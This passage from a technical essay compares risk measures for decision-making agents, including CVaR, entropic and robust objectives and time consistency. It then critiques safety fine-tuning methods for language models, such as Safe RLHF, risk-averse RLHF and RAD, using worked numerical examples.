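CVaR is also the mean under an imaginary adversary who may raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X]:\;Q(\omega)\le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha}\ \text{for every outcome }\omega\Big\}$$

At α = 5%, the adversary can make the chatbot's bad answers 20 times as likely. Bad answers then make up 20% of the total, and the mean is 0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × 1 = −2.2. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as the adversary's budget. At α = 1 the adversary can change nothing, and as α approaches zero they can put all the probability on the worst possible outcome. But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero in the designer's model stays at zero for every α.

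The entropic measure can be interpreted similarly. The adversary may choose any probabilities for the possible outcomes, but incurs a penalty of 1/γ per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original probabilities (the same quantity used to penalise drift in RLHF).

In a *robust decision process*, the adversary instead chooses how the world works. The designer lists a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible transition probabilities and solves

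$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that this objective guards against ignorance about the world but is neutral towards chance, because it still averages over outcomes within each model. Suppose a designer knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 45% and 55%. Even in the worst case, 45%, staking everything in the coin toss multiplies mean wealth by 1.005 per round. The robust policy therefore stakes everything, and its owner will almost surely go broke.

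An agent's expected total also depends on whether the unknown probabilities stay the same throughout a run. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 point per step until it drops out, and its chance of staying in could be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total is about 2.56 if one unknown chance applies to the whole run, and 1.82 if every step has a new one. The first figure is higher because it includes some worlds in which the agent hardly ever drops out. In the worst case, the agent earns 1 point and drops out immediately.

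### Limiting the probability of ruin

A designer can also keep the expectation and add a *chance constraint*:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(\text{the run reaches a fatal state})\le\delta$$

If a fatal state is one that leaves the return below some threshold $z$, the constraint is the same as requiring the VaR at level δ to be at least $z$.

The delivery robot earns 90 points for a successful direct trip and 80 for the safe route, and each direct trip carries a 1% chance that the crowd destroys it. If the robot has exactly 100 trips to make and is worth nothing afterwards, the policy with the highest expected total uses the safe route for the first 89 trips and the direct route for the last 11, when the robot has few future points left to lose. Under this policy, the crowd destroys about 10.5% of robots. Limiting that share to 5% allows at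 most five direct trips, since the probability of surviving five is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and the probability of surviving six is about 0.941. The best time for those five trips is still at the end.

The designer has to state what period the limit covers. A limit of 1% per trip would let the robot take the direct route every time, and 63% of robots would not survive 100 trips, far more than a limit of 5% per lifetime would allow.

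### The criteria on one game

In one round of the coin toss, a player who stakes a fraction $F$ of their wealth gains $0.5F$ or loses $0.4F$. For α up to 0.5, the worst outcomes are all losses and the CVaR is $-0.4F$. Above 0.5 it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{0.5\,(-0.4F)+(\alpha-0.5)\,0.5F}{\alpha}=\frac{0.5\alpha-0.45}{\alpha}\,F$$

This is positive only if α exceeds 0.9. An agent maximising CVaR therefore stakes everything when α is above 0.9 and nothing when it is below. No value of α makes the agent stake a quarter, the fraction that maximises growth.

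The table also includes the bet from the end of the previous section, which gains 10% of the stake with probability 99% and otherwise loses all of it.

| Criterion | Stake in the coin toss | Stake in the bet with a rare total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 100% | 100% |
| CVaR, α = 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Growth rate | 25% | 89% |
| Entropic, γ = 1 (initial wealth = 1) | 25% | 100% |
| CVaR, α = 50% | 0 | 100% |
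| VaR, α = 5% | 0 | 100% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |

An agent maximising CVaR at 50% is more cautious than a growth maximiser in the coin toss but bolder in the other bet, where it will eventually lose everything if it keeps playing. CVaR at 50% penalises common moderate losses heavily, while the growth maximiser's logarithm penalises losses by the share of the player's wealth they take. So it makes little sense to ask for a "more cautious" objective without saying which risks it should avoid.

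The all-or-nothing stakes follow from one of the four conditions that Shapiro and Li list for a *coherent* risk measure. Better outcomes must give a better score, adding a sure amount must add the same amount to the score, mixing two risks must not be worse than the average of the two, and doubling all gains and losses must double the score. The last condition makes a bet's score proportional to the stake, so no coherent measure can single out a partial stake as the best in one round. Neither can VaR, which meets every condition except the one about mixing.

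The entropic measure avoids this because it does not scale in proportion to the stake. Its best stake is $\ln(1.25)/(0.9\gamma)$, or about $0.248/\gamma$ in units of initial wealth. For γ = 1, this is almost the Kelly fraction. But the stake is a fixed amount, so a player who becomes ten times richer stakes only 2.5% of their wealth, while one who has lost three quarters of it stakes nearly everything they have left.

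Applying a measure to a whole run instead of a single round also changes the results. Suppose a player must stake the same fraction of wealth in every round and wants the highest 5% VaR of final wealth. The best stake is zero for 100 rounds, 13% for 1,000 and 21% for 10,000, approaching 25% as the game gets longer. Over very long horizons, maximising a quantile of final wealth therefore becomes equivalent to maximising the growth rate.

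### When the exponential also maximises growth

Baumann and colleagues found that an exponential transformation suits returns that change logarithmically over time, but the sign of the exponent depends on whether the return rises or falls. Under Peters and Adamou's rule, the transformation must be steep where fluctuations are small. If a return rises ever more slowly, its steps shrink as it gets higher, so the transformation must get steeper at higher values, as the risk-seeking exponential does. The risk-averse exponential, which underlies the entropic measure, suits a return that falls ever more slowly, such as the running total of penalties for a robot arm that loses points according to its distance from a target and gradually closes in on it.

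Wealth in the coin toss fits neither description, since its fluctuations are proportional to its size. This helps explain why Baumann and colleagues' risk-averse agents staked nothing. The agents started with 100 points, and at γ = 1 the best stake for a single round would be 0.25 points, or 0.25% of their wealth.

A designer who wants adjustable caution in a compounding task can apply the entropic measure to the logarithm of wealth. This gives $-\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}[W^{-\gamma}]$, which approaches the growth objective as γ goes to zero. At γ = 1 the best stake is 12.5%, which is almost the same as half-Kelly betting and doesn't depend on wealth.

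### Plans that stop being best halfway

An agent that optimises a risk measure can later prefer a different action from the one it planned. The payoffs in this example come from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023). A fair coin first sends the agent to state A or state B. In B it receives 10 points. In A it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives it 100 points with probability 0.6 and loses it 50 otherwise. The agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.7.

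| Action in state A | CVaR seen from the start | CVaR seen from A |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Gamble | −7.1 | 14.3 |

At the start, the better plan is to take the 0, but once the agent reaches A, the gamble has the higher CVaR. From the start, the 100 falls in the best 30% of outcomes, so it does not count, while the −50 counts in full. From A, the chance of a loss is only 40%, so the worst 70% of outcomes include some wins.

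A *static* risk measure applies once, to the total return. A *nested* one applies at every stage, to the current reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) writes it as a recursion:

$$\varrho_{t}(X_t,X_{t+1},\dots)=\rho_t\big(X_t+\varrho_{t+1}(X_{t+1},\dots)\big)$$

An agent that works backwards through this recursion has no reason to change its plan later, a property called *time consistency*. Lin, Ren and Zhou choose a nested measure in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2022) because it has this property and lets them calculate the best policy stage by stage.

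But a consistent plan can still be a bad one. In the example, nested CVaR values the gamble at 14.3 in A and the whole game at 11.2, so the agent gambles, and the worst 70% of its runs average −7.1. In other tasks, nested measures make the agent too cautious. In the additive coin toss, each round wins 0.5 or loses 0.4 of the original stake. With α = 50%, nested CVaR values every round at −0.4 and therefore 100 rounds at −40, yet the worst half of all 100-round runs end with an average profit of about 1.4 times the stake.

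Shapiro and Li show that time consistency can be easy to achieve. For any policy that no alternative beats in every circumstance, they construct conditional risk measures under which the policy is time-consistent. The designer still has to decide whose assessment of the risk should count. If one user lives through the whole run, the assessment made at the start is a reasonable choice. If different people join at different stages, the assessment made at state A may matter more to those who join there.

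The conflict does not arise for the entropic measure without discounting, because the exponential of a sum is a product, which makes the static and nested versions identical. Shapiro and Li report that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, the two versions are identical only for the expectation and the worst case.

### Computing a policy with the best CVaR

*Dynamic programming* works backwards from the last step, using the values of the possible next states to find the best action in each state. It cannot maximise static CVaR directly, because the right action in A depends on what would have happened in B. One solution is to let the agent remember a target.

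1. Fix a threshold $z$, as in the variational formula.
2. Add to the state how far the run's return is still below $z$.
3. Work backwards to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall.
4. Repeat this for other thresholds, and keep the policy with the highest value of $z$ minus the shortfall divided by α.

In the example, the best threshold is 10. At A, the certain 0 falls short of it by 10, while the gamble falls short by 0.4 × 60 = 24 on average, so the agent takes the 0 and keeps to its original plan. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies this method to CVaR, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends the idea of an augmented state to other properties of the return distribution. The drawback is that the algorithm must handle a continuous state even in a small task, because the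 distance to the threshold can take any value.

To avoid this, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the agent keep track of a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. They started from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(X\mid s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the true probability of reaching state $s$, and $\zeta_s$ is the probability the adversary assigns to it, which can be at most $p_s/\alpha$. Each state thus gets its own risk level. Chow and colleagues then let the agent choose the best action for each level. Researchers later used this method in many algorithms, believing it would find the best policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

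Hau and colleagues proved that no grid is fine enough. At α = 0.5 in their example, the best policy takes the certain 0 and has a CVaR of 0, but the method gives a value of 4. The method goes wrong because it lets the agent respond to the adversary, whereas in the true problem the agent commits to a plan and the adversary responds. If the agent plans to take the 0, the adversary sends it to A every time and the mean is 0. If it plans to gamble, the adversary sends it to A 40% of the time and makes the gamble fail, for a mean of −14. When the agent responds instead, the adversary's best choice is a 60% chance of A, with a mean of 4, which no actual policy achieves. The error also affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles, where overestimating the value of the worst outcomes could be dangerous.

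In later work, Godbout and Durand prove that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and identify exactly when the two differ. They also show that no single policy works for every level of risk aversion. In their version of the example, A offers three actions, and starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each require a different one. But the running risk level in A is 0.5 in all three cases, so the agent cannot tell them apart. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level a developer cares about.

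Benyamine and colleagues prove a related limit for problems with uncertain transition probabilities. If the measure depends only on the distribution of the expected return across possible worlds, and meets some technical conditions, then ordinary dynamic programming works only for the mean, the worst case and the best case. Other such measures require an augmented state, a nested measure or a different kind of algorithm, such as direct gradient descent. VaR is a different kind of exception. Hau and colleagues show that a method based on risk levels can find the best policy for the VaR of a run. This works because VaR's formula contains a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and the order of two maximisations can be swapped without changing the result.

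Training for CVaR alone may produce a needlessly poor policy, even with an exact algorithm, because CVaR does not depend on how good the better outcomes are. Once a run is sure to end above the threshold, the agent has no incentive to improve the outcome further. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best CVaR and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest mean.

### Risk in tasks without an end

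Rojas and Lee argue that neither static nor nested measures suit an agent that must keep learning indefinitely. A static measure needs a final date. If the date is finite, later events don't count, and if it is infinite, the agent needs unlimited memory. They reject nested measures because they think time consistency prevents new observations from changing how risky one option looks compared with another.

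The case against nested measures is overstated. The ordinary expectation is nested and time-consistent, yet an agent that maximises it can still change its mind whenever it learns something new. Time consistency rules out only a change of mind that the agent could have foreseen because it would happen in every possible future.

As an alternative, they propose *ergodic risk measures*, which an agent can estimate from a recent stretch of experience. Their main example is the long-run average of the risk at each step:

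$$\bar\rho=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac1h\sum_{n=1}^{h}\rho(R_n)$$

where $R_n$ is the reward at step $n$. They tested it with CVaR in the task with a red and a blue state. In one experiment, the rewards stayed the same but the agent's risk attitude shifted from nearly neutral to strongly averse. Across 50 runs, the agents first learned to stay in the blue state and then moved to the red one, as they should.

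This objective is easy to interpret, but it measures the risk of single steps, not of runs. Ten bad steps in a row count the same as ten spread over a year, although ten in a row may bankrupt the owner. The objective also relies on the unichain condition or a similar one, which fails if an irreversible choice leads to different futures.

### Caution without a risk measure

An agent that maximises an ordinary expectation can also behave cautiously if its planning includes the possibility of ruin. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent that moves up and down a line with catastrophe at zero. The reward is the change in position, and the discount factor is 0.95.

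In one configuration, a safe action adds 1, and a risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the best policy takes the safe action in the 30 positions nearest to catastrophe, where one loss would end the run.

In a declining environment, the opposite happens. Suppose the safe action loses 16, and the risky one wins 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The agent gambles in the 16 positions nearest to zero, because there the safe action leads immediately to catastrophe. Chen found that the agent gambled next to catastrophe in all 69 declining configurations. Agents that learned by trial and error, without knowing the odds, behaved similarly.

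Chen compares this with *prospect theory*, a psychological account of choice according to which people feel losses about 2.25 times as strongly as equal gains. The analogous ratio for the agent is the future value it gives up after a loss, divided by the future value it gains after a win. Far from catastrophe, the ratio approaches

$$\bar\lambda=\frac{z^{-r}-1}{1-z},\qquad\text{where } \beta\big[p\,z+(1-p)\,z^{-r}\big]=1 \text{ and } 0<z<1$$

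Here $p$ is the probability of winning, β is the discount factor, and $r$ is the size of a loss relative to a win. In the growing environment the ratio is about 2.23, and even with equal gains and losses it would be 2.14.

The similarity to human loss aversion is less meaningful than it looks, because the agent's caution affects its decisions only close to ruin. Far from catastrophe, the future value lost and the future value gained both shrink towards zero, although their ratio stays above 2. The agent always chooses the risky action there, as it would if catastrophe did not exist.

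That caution still matters for designers. When rewards are additive, a long enough horizon may be all the protection an agent needs, as it was for the delivery robot, and adding a risk measure may make the agent too risk-averse. The declining environment also shows that an agent that cannot avoid failure may take desperate gambles even when its objective has not changed.

### The case against the worst case

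Optimising for the pure worst case, which seems the safest criterion, rules out even a 1% stake in the coin toss, although that stake has a positive growth rate. The problem is worse in most real tasks, because every action has some tiny chance of ending terribly. If a robot could be hit by a truck on any route, and the garage could burn down while it waits, then all its policies have the same worst outcome, and the criterion cannot rank them even if that outcome is much more likely under some than others. Robust decision processes are less extreme because they optimise for the worst model rather than the worst run. Even so, Rigter warns that they may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a highly unlikely one, and Lin and colleagues make a similar complaint about uncertainty over probability distributions.

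The result also depends heavily on which possibilities the designer lists. In the coin toss, the expected profit is positive if the probability of heads is above 4/9, or about 44.4%. If the designer allows for any probability between 45% and 55%, the robust policy stakes everything, but widening the range to 44–56% makes it stake nothing. Evidence about a real coin is rarely precise enough to choose between these ranges, and evidence about a city full of pedestrians is even less likely to be. If the designer leaves out the danger that occurs, optimising for the worst of the remaining possibilities offers no protection against it.

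One way to avoid paralysis is *minimax regret*, which Rigter also studies. This method measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each plausible model, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the probability of heads lies between 40% and 60%, a player who stakes a fraction $F$ of their wealth gives up an expected $0.04F$ at 40% and $0.14(1-F)$ at 60%. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, at a stake of about 78%. But regret here is measured in expected profit, and if the coin is in fact fair, a typical player who keeps staking 78% will go broke.

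## Training language models against rare bad outputs

Developers of language models face the same choice of objective when they try to prevent harmful answers. One common approach gives every output a harm score, positive if it is harmful and negative if it is harmless, and keeps the average score below a limit. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's outputs score −1 and 1% score +50. The mean is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49, so the chatbot passes a limit of zero even though one output in a hundred is very harmful. With these scores, the share of harmful outputs could rise to almost 2% before the mean reached zero.

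### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of limit to language models. In ordinary RLHF, a labeler who compares a detailed answer to a dangerous question with a polite refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the two separately. The workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

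The helpfulness rankings yield a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together yield a *cost model* $C$, in which the labels fix the zero point. A cost of $C$ corresponds roughly to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-C})$ that a worker would call the answer harmful. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

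where $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. Dai and colleagues first write down a much stricter goal, that every response to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero. They replace it with the limit on the mean because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible responses.

The algorithm gives each output a score of $R-\lambda C$. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. Because the penalty is linear, lowering a cost from −5 to −10 counts as much as lowering another from +2.5 to −2.5, even though the first change reduces the probability of harm from 0.7% to 0.005% and the second reduces it from 92% to 8%. A model can therefore give more harmful answers and stay within the limit by making its harmless answers even more obviously harmless. If harmless answers cost −10 and harmful ones +10, half of all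 answers could be harmful without exceeding a limit of zero.

A larger margin makes the limit stricter but leaves this loophole open. With $d=0.5$, the chatbot from the beginning of this section fails, while one that does the same harm in 0.9% of its outputs passes.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers also searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, shows that the harm scores of Alpaca-7B's answers to adversarial prompts shifted downwards after the training. This is encouraging, but a few answers could still be very harmful.

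Later methods keep the trade-off between reward and cost but enforce it differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights. It also describes HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the limit holds. This guards against an estimate of the mean that meets the limit only by chance, but with enough data the chatbot with a mean of −0.49 would still pass.

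### Training on the worst samples

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object that a limit on the mean lets good outputs offset bad ones. Their *risk-averse RLHF* has no separate cost model and approximately maximises the CVaR of the return, which is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns.

1. Fine-tune the model on examples of good text.
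2. Generate a batch of responses to different prompts, score them, and sort them by return.
3. In the early iterations, learn from the whole batch. Then steadily shrink the part used for learning until only the worst fraction α remains.
4. Update the model with PPO on the selected samples, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The gradual schedule matters because a model that sees only its failures has no examples of success to imitate.

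Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, and two others were to continue online comments or web text without toxicity. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the hardest prompts, such as reviews that begin very negatively.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
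|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Online comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity results are fairly solid, since they varied little across three training runs. But the GPT-2 film review scores varied by roughly half the difference between the methods or more, and GPT-J had only one run. The side effects were small, with GPT-2's *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rising from 44.3 to 47.4. More cautious training reduced fluency further. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score over all test reviews from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

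These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, risk-averse RLHF also did better than ordinary RLHF on prompts in general, although ordinary RLHF is supposed to maximise the average. Part of the gain may therefore come from pushing the model further from its starting point, which the higher perplexity also suggests. Second, the test averages over continuations of difficult prompts, so a model could score well and still produce a terrible answer to one ordinary question in a thousand.

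### One model for many levels of caution

A developer who uses risk-averse RLHF has to choose α before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so that a medical service could ask for more caution than a creative-writing tool. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

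where $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ is a random response at risk level α, and $G$ is its reward minus the penalty for drift. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw some prompts and a risk level for each.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt at its risk level.
3. Let a small extra network predict a threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level, and give each response the value $\eta-\frac1\alpha(\eta-G)_+$. This is the variational formula for CVaR, so all responses above the threshold get the same value and those below it lose $1/\alpha$ points for every point of shortfall.
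4. Adjust both the language model and the threshold network to raise the average value.

A second small network uses α to mix five sets of changes to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. Writing the risk level into the prompt instead worked less well.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The table shows the CVaR at two of these levels for a task that penalises harmful answers and for the film reviews.

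| Model | Harm task, α = 0.2 | Harm task, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

As Liu and colleagues set out to show, the risk-conditioned model nearly matches a collection of separately trained models. They report comparable results for models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. When an independent language model compared answers on the harm task, the separate models won between 52% and 56% of comparisons.

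The case for an adjustable risk level is weaker. On the harm task, the model trained only for α = 0.1 came within 0.06 points of the risk-conditioned model at both levels, while results varied by about 0.2 points between runs. A developer could have trained just one cautious model for this task. The task also does not score helpfulness, so it cannot show whether a less cautious setting gives users better answers. The film review results give more reason to adjust α, but they varied more than the harm results.

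Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted procedure for choosing α. Even their most cautious level covers the worst tenth of responses, far more than just the rare ones. If an output that scores 50 instead of −1, where higher is worse, appears once in a million responses, it worsens the CVaR at 10% by only about 0.0005 points.

### Bad prompts and bad luck

Liu and colleagues' objective takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. It therefore catches bad responses that a model gives only occasionally by chance, but the averaging can hide prompts on which the model always fails.

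Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one −15. Model A always answers nine out of ten prompts well and the tenth badly. Model B answers each prompt badly one time in ten.

| Objective | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| CVaR at 10% for each prompt, then averaged over prompts | −0.6 | −15 |
| CVaR at 10% over all responses together | −15 | −15 |

Training on the per-prompt objective would strongly favour model A. If the tenth prompt is a question about a rare disease, or any question in a particular language, the people who ask it get a bad answer every time. Making α smaller doesn't help them, because their answers don't vary, so the CVaR for their prompt is the same at every α.

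The algorithm of Chaudhary and colleagues does better here because it takes the worst samples from a batch that covers many prompts. (Liu and colleagues describe risk-averse RLHF with the per-prompt formula, which does not match that algorithm.) But pooling responses requires scores that are comparable between prompts, and a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores are not, because its training fixes only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The "worst" samples in a batch may then be good answers to prompts that happen to have low scores. The sentiment and toxicity classifiers that Chaudhary and colleagues used avoid this problem, as does the cost model in Safe RLHF, whose zero point comes from safety labels.

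Even a pooled objective is computed from responses without regard to who received them, so its value is the same whether a hundred people each get one bad answer or one person gets a hundred. A developer who cares about the difference has to group the responses by user before computing the risk.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's entire distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Ideally, the new model's cost should be no higher at any quantile. For example, its median output should be at least as harmless as the reference's, and its worst 1% of outputs should start at no higher a cost. This condition, called *first-order stochastic dominance*, would rule out accepting a worse extreme in exchange for a better average.

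Their method, RAD, does not enforce dominance itself. It maximises reward subject to

$$\int_0^1\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$ and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula adds up the improvements and leaves out the quantiles at which the new model is worse.

An example with four quantiles shows the consequence. Each row represents a quarter of the outputs, ordered from least to most harmful, and the required improvement κ is 10, as in the experiments.

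| Quarter of outputs | Cost, reference | Cost, new model | Improvement | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmless | −4 | −24 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | −2 | −22 | 20 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| Most harmful | 6 | 30 | −24 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −9 | 9 | 15 |

The new model passes with 15 points, although the cost of its most harmful quarter has risen from 6 to 30. It would have failed an equivalent limit in Safe RLHF, a mean cost of at most −10. The sum of the positive gaps is always at least as large as the sum of all the gaps, so any model that meets the limit on the mean also meets the RAD constraint. Without weights, RAD's constraint is therefore weaker than the limit on the mean it is supposed to replace.

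Chittepu and colleagues also give each quantile a weight $w(q)$, and they relate the result to spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles with such weights. If $\rho_w$ is the spectral risk and $L_w$ the weighted sum of positive gaps, then

$$\rho_w(\text{ref})-\rho_w(\text{new})=L_w(\text{new},\text{ref})-L_w(\text{ref},\text{new})$$

The last term adds up the quantiles at which the new model is worse. With equal weights, the example gives 15 − 6 = 9. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if this last term vanishes, and that it typically approaches zero as training converges. They report only the difference between the two sums, which doesn't show whether the last term vanished.

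Giving more weight to the harmful end helps, but the constraint can still pass a model whose worst outputs have become worse on average. If only the worst half of the outputs counts, the improvements are 20 and −24. The constraint counts them as 20 and 0, which average 10, so the model passes. Yet the average cost of its worst half, which is the risk measure these weights represent, has risen from 3 to 5. If only the worst quarter counts, the model fails, as it should. But a real quarter contains many outputs, so an improvement at the 80th percentile can offset a deterioration at the 99th. Putting all the weight on a single quantile prevents this but ignores everything beyond that quantile. A developer who wants a guarantee should limit the spectral risk directly, or also require the sum of the deteriorations to stay near zero.

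RAD may still reduce harm in practice because of how the algorithm works. It samples outputs, computes the cost quantiles, and adjusts the model with REINFORCE. Each output gets a bonus for every improved quantile whose cost it does not exceed. Outputs with low costs collect many bonuses and outputs with extreme costs collect few or none, so training shifts probability away from the extremes. (A smoothed *optimal transport* calculation, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, supplies the size of the bonuses.)

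Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the *BeaverTails* data. They measured the share of safe answers with the same cost model they used for training. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers.

| Model | Safe answers | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
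|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights (worst 10%) | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

With equal weights, RAD is no better than Safe RLHF, which fits the argument above. The versions that emphasise the harmful end do better. As expected, the CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst tenth. Its answers were less helpful according to the reward model, whereas the exponential version's were about as helpful as Safe RLHF's. The exponential version therefore looks like the best compromise.

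These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the constraint, because Safe RLHF used PPO and RAD used REINFORCE. The choice of algorithm also explains why RAD needed two A100 GPUs and Safe RLHF needed four, since PPO trains an additional network. Dominance compares sorted costs, so it would not detect a model becoming safer for one kind of prompt and equally more dangerous for another, because the overall distribution would stay the same.

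### Searching for failures

All the methods so far learn from outputs that the model produces. If a bad output has a probability of one in a thousand, about 90% of batches of 100 samples don't contain it. In those batches, risk-averse RLHF trains on the worst of 100 acceptable answers. As the model improves, its remaining failures appear in even fewer batches.

To address this, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to look for bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, aims to draw responses to a prompt $x$ from the distribution

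$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma r(x,y)}$$

which favours outputs that have a low reward $r$ but that the main model $\pi$ is still reasonably likely to produce. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and a bad one with a probability of 0.1% is worth −5. With γ = 1, the bad answer makes up 29% of the new distribution, and with γ = 2 more than 99%.

Each training step has three parts.

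1. The main model generates answers, and REINFORCE makes those with high rewards more likely.
2. The second model generates answers, and the algorithm weights them so that they approximate a sample from σ. It then directly reduces the main model's probability of producing them.
3. The second model learns to imitate σ more closely, with a training objective that encourages it to cover many kinds of failure and not just one.

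The exponential is the same as in the entropic risk measure. With perfect sampling, the second part raises this measure of the reward for each prompt, so RePULSe maximises a weighted sum of the mean reward and the entropic measure, averaged over prompts. It therefore shares the weakness of the per-prompt CVaR. If all the answers to a prompt are equally bad, σ is identical to the model's own distribution and the second part has no effect.

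Zhao and colleagues first tried a problem small enough that they could calculate the probability of bad outputs exactly. DistilGPT2 had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, while earning almost the same average reward.

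They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. Where bad outputs were already rare, RePULSe gave a better combination of average reward and safety than the alternatives. It also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds a harmful suffix to the prompt, but that test used only ten prompts.

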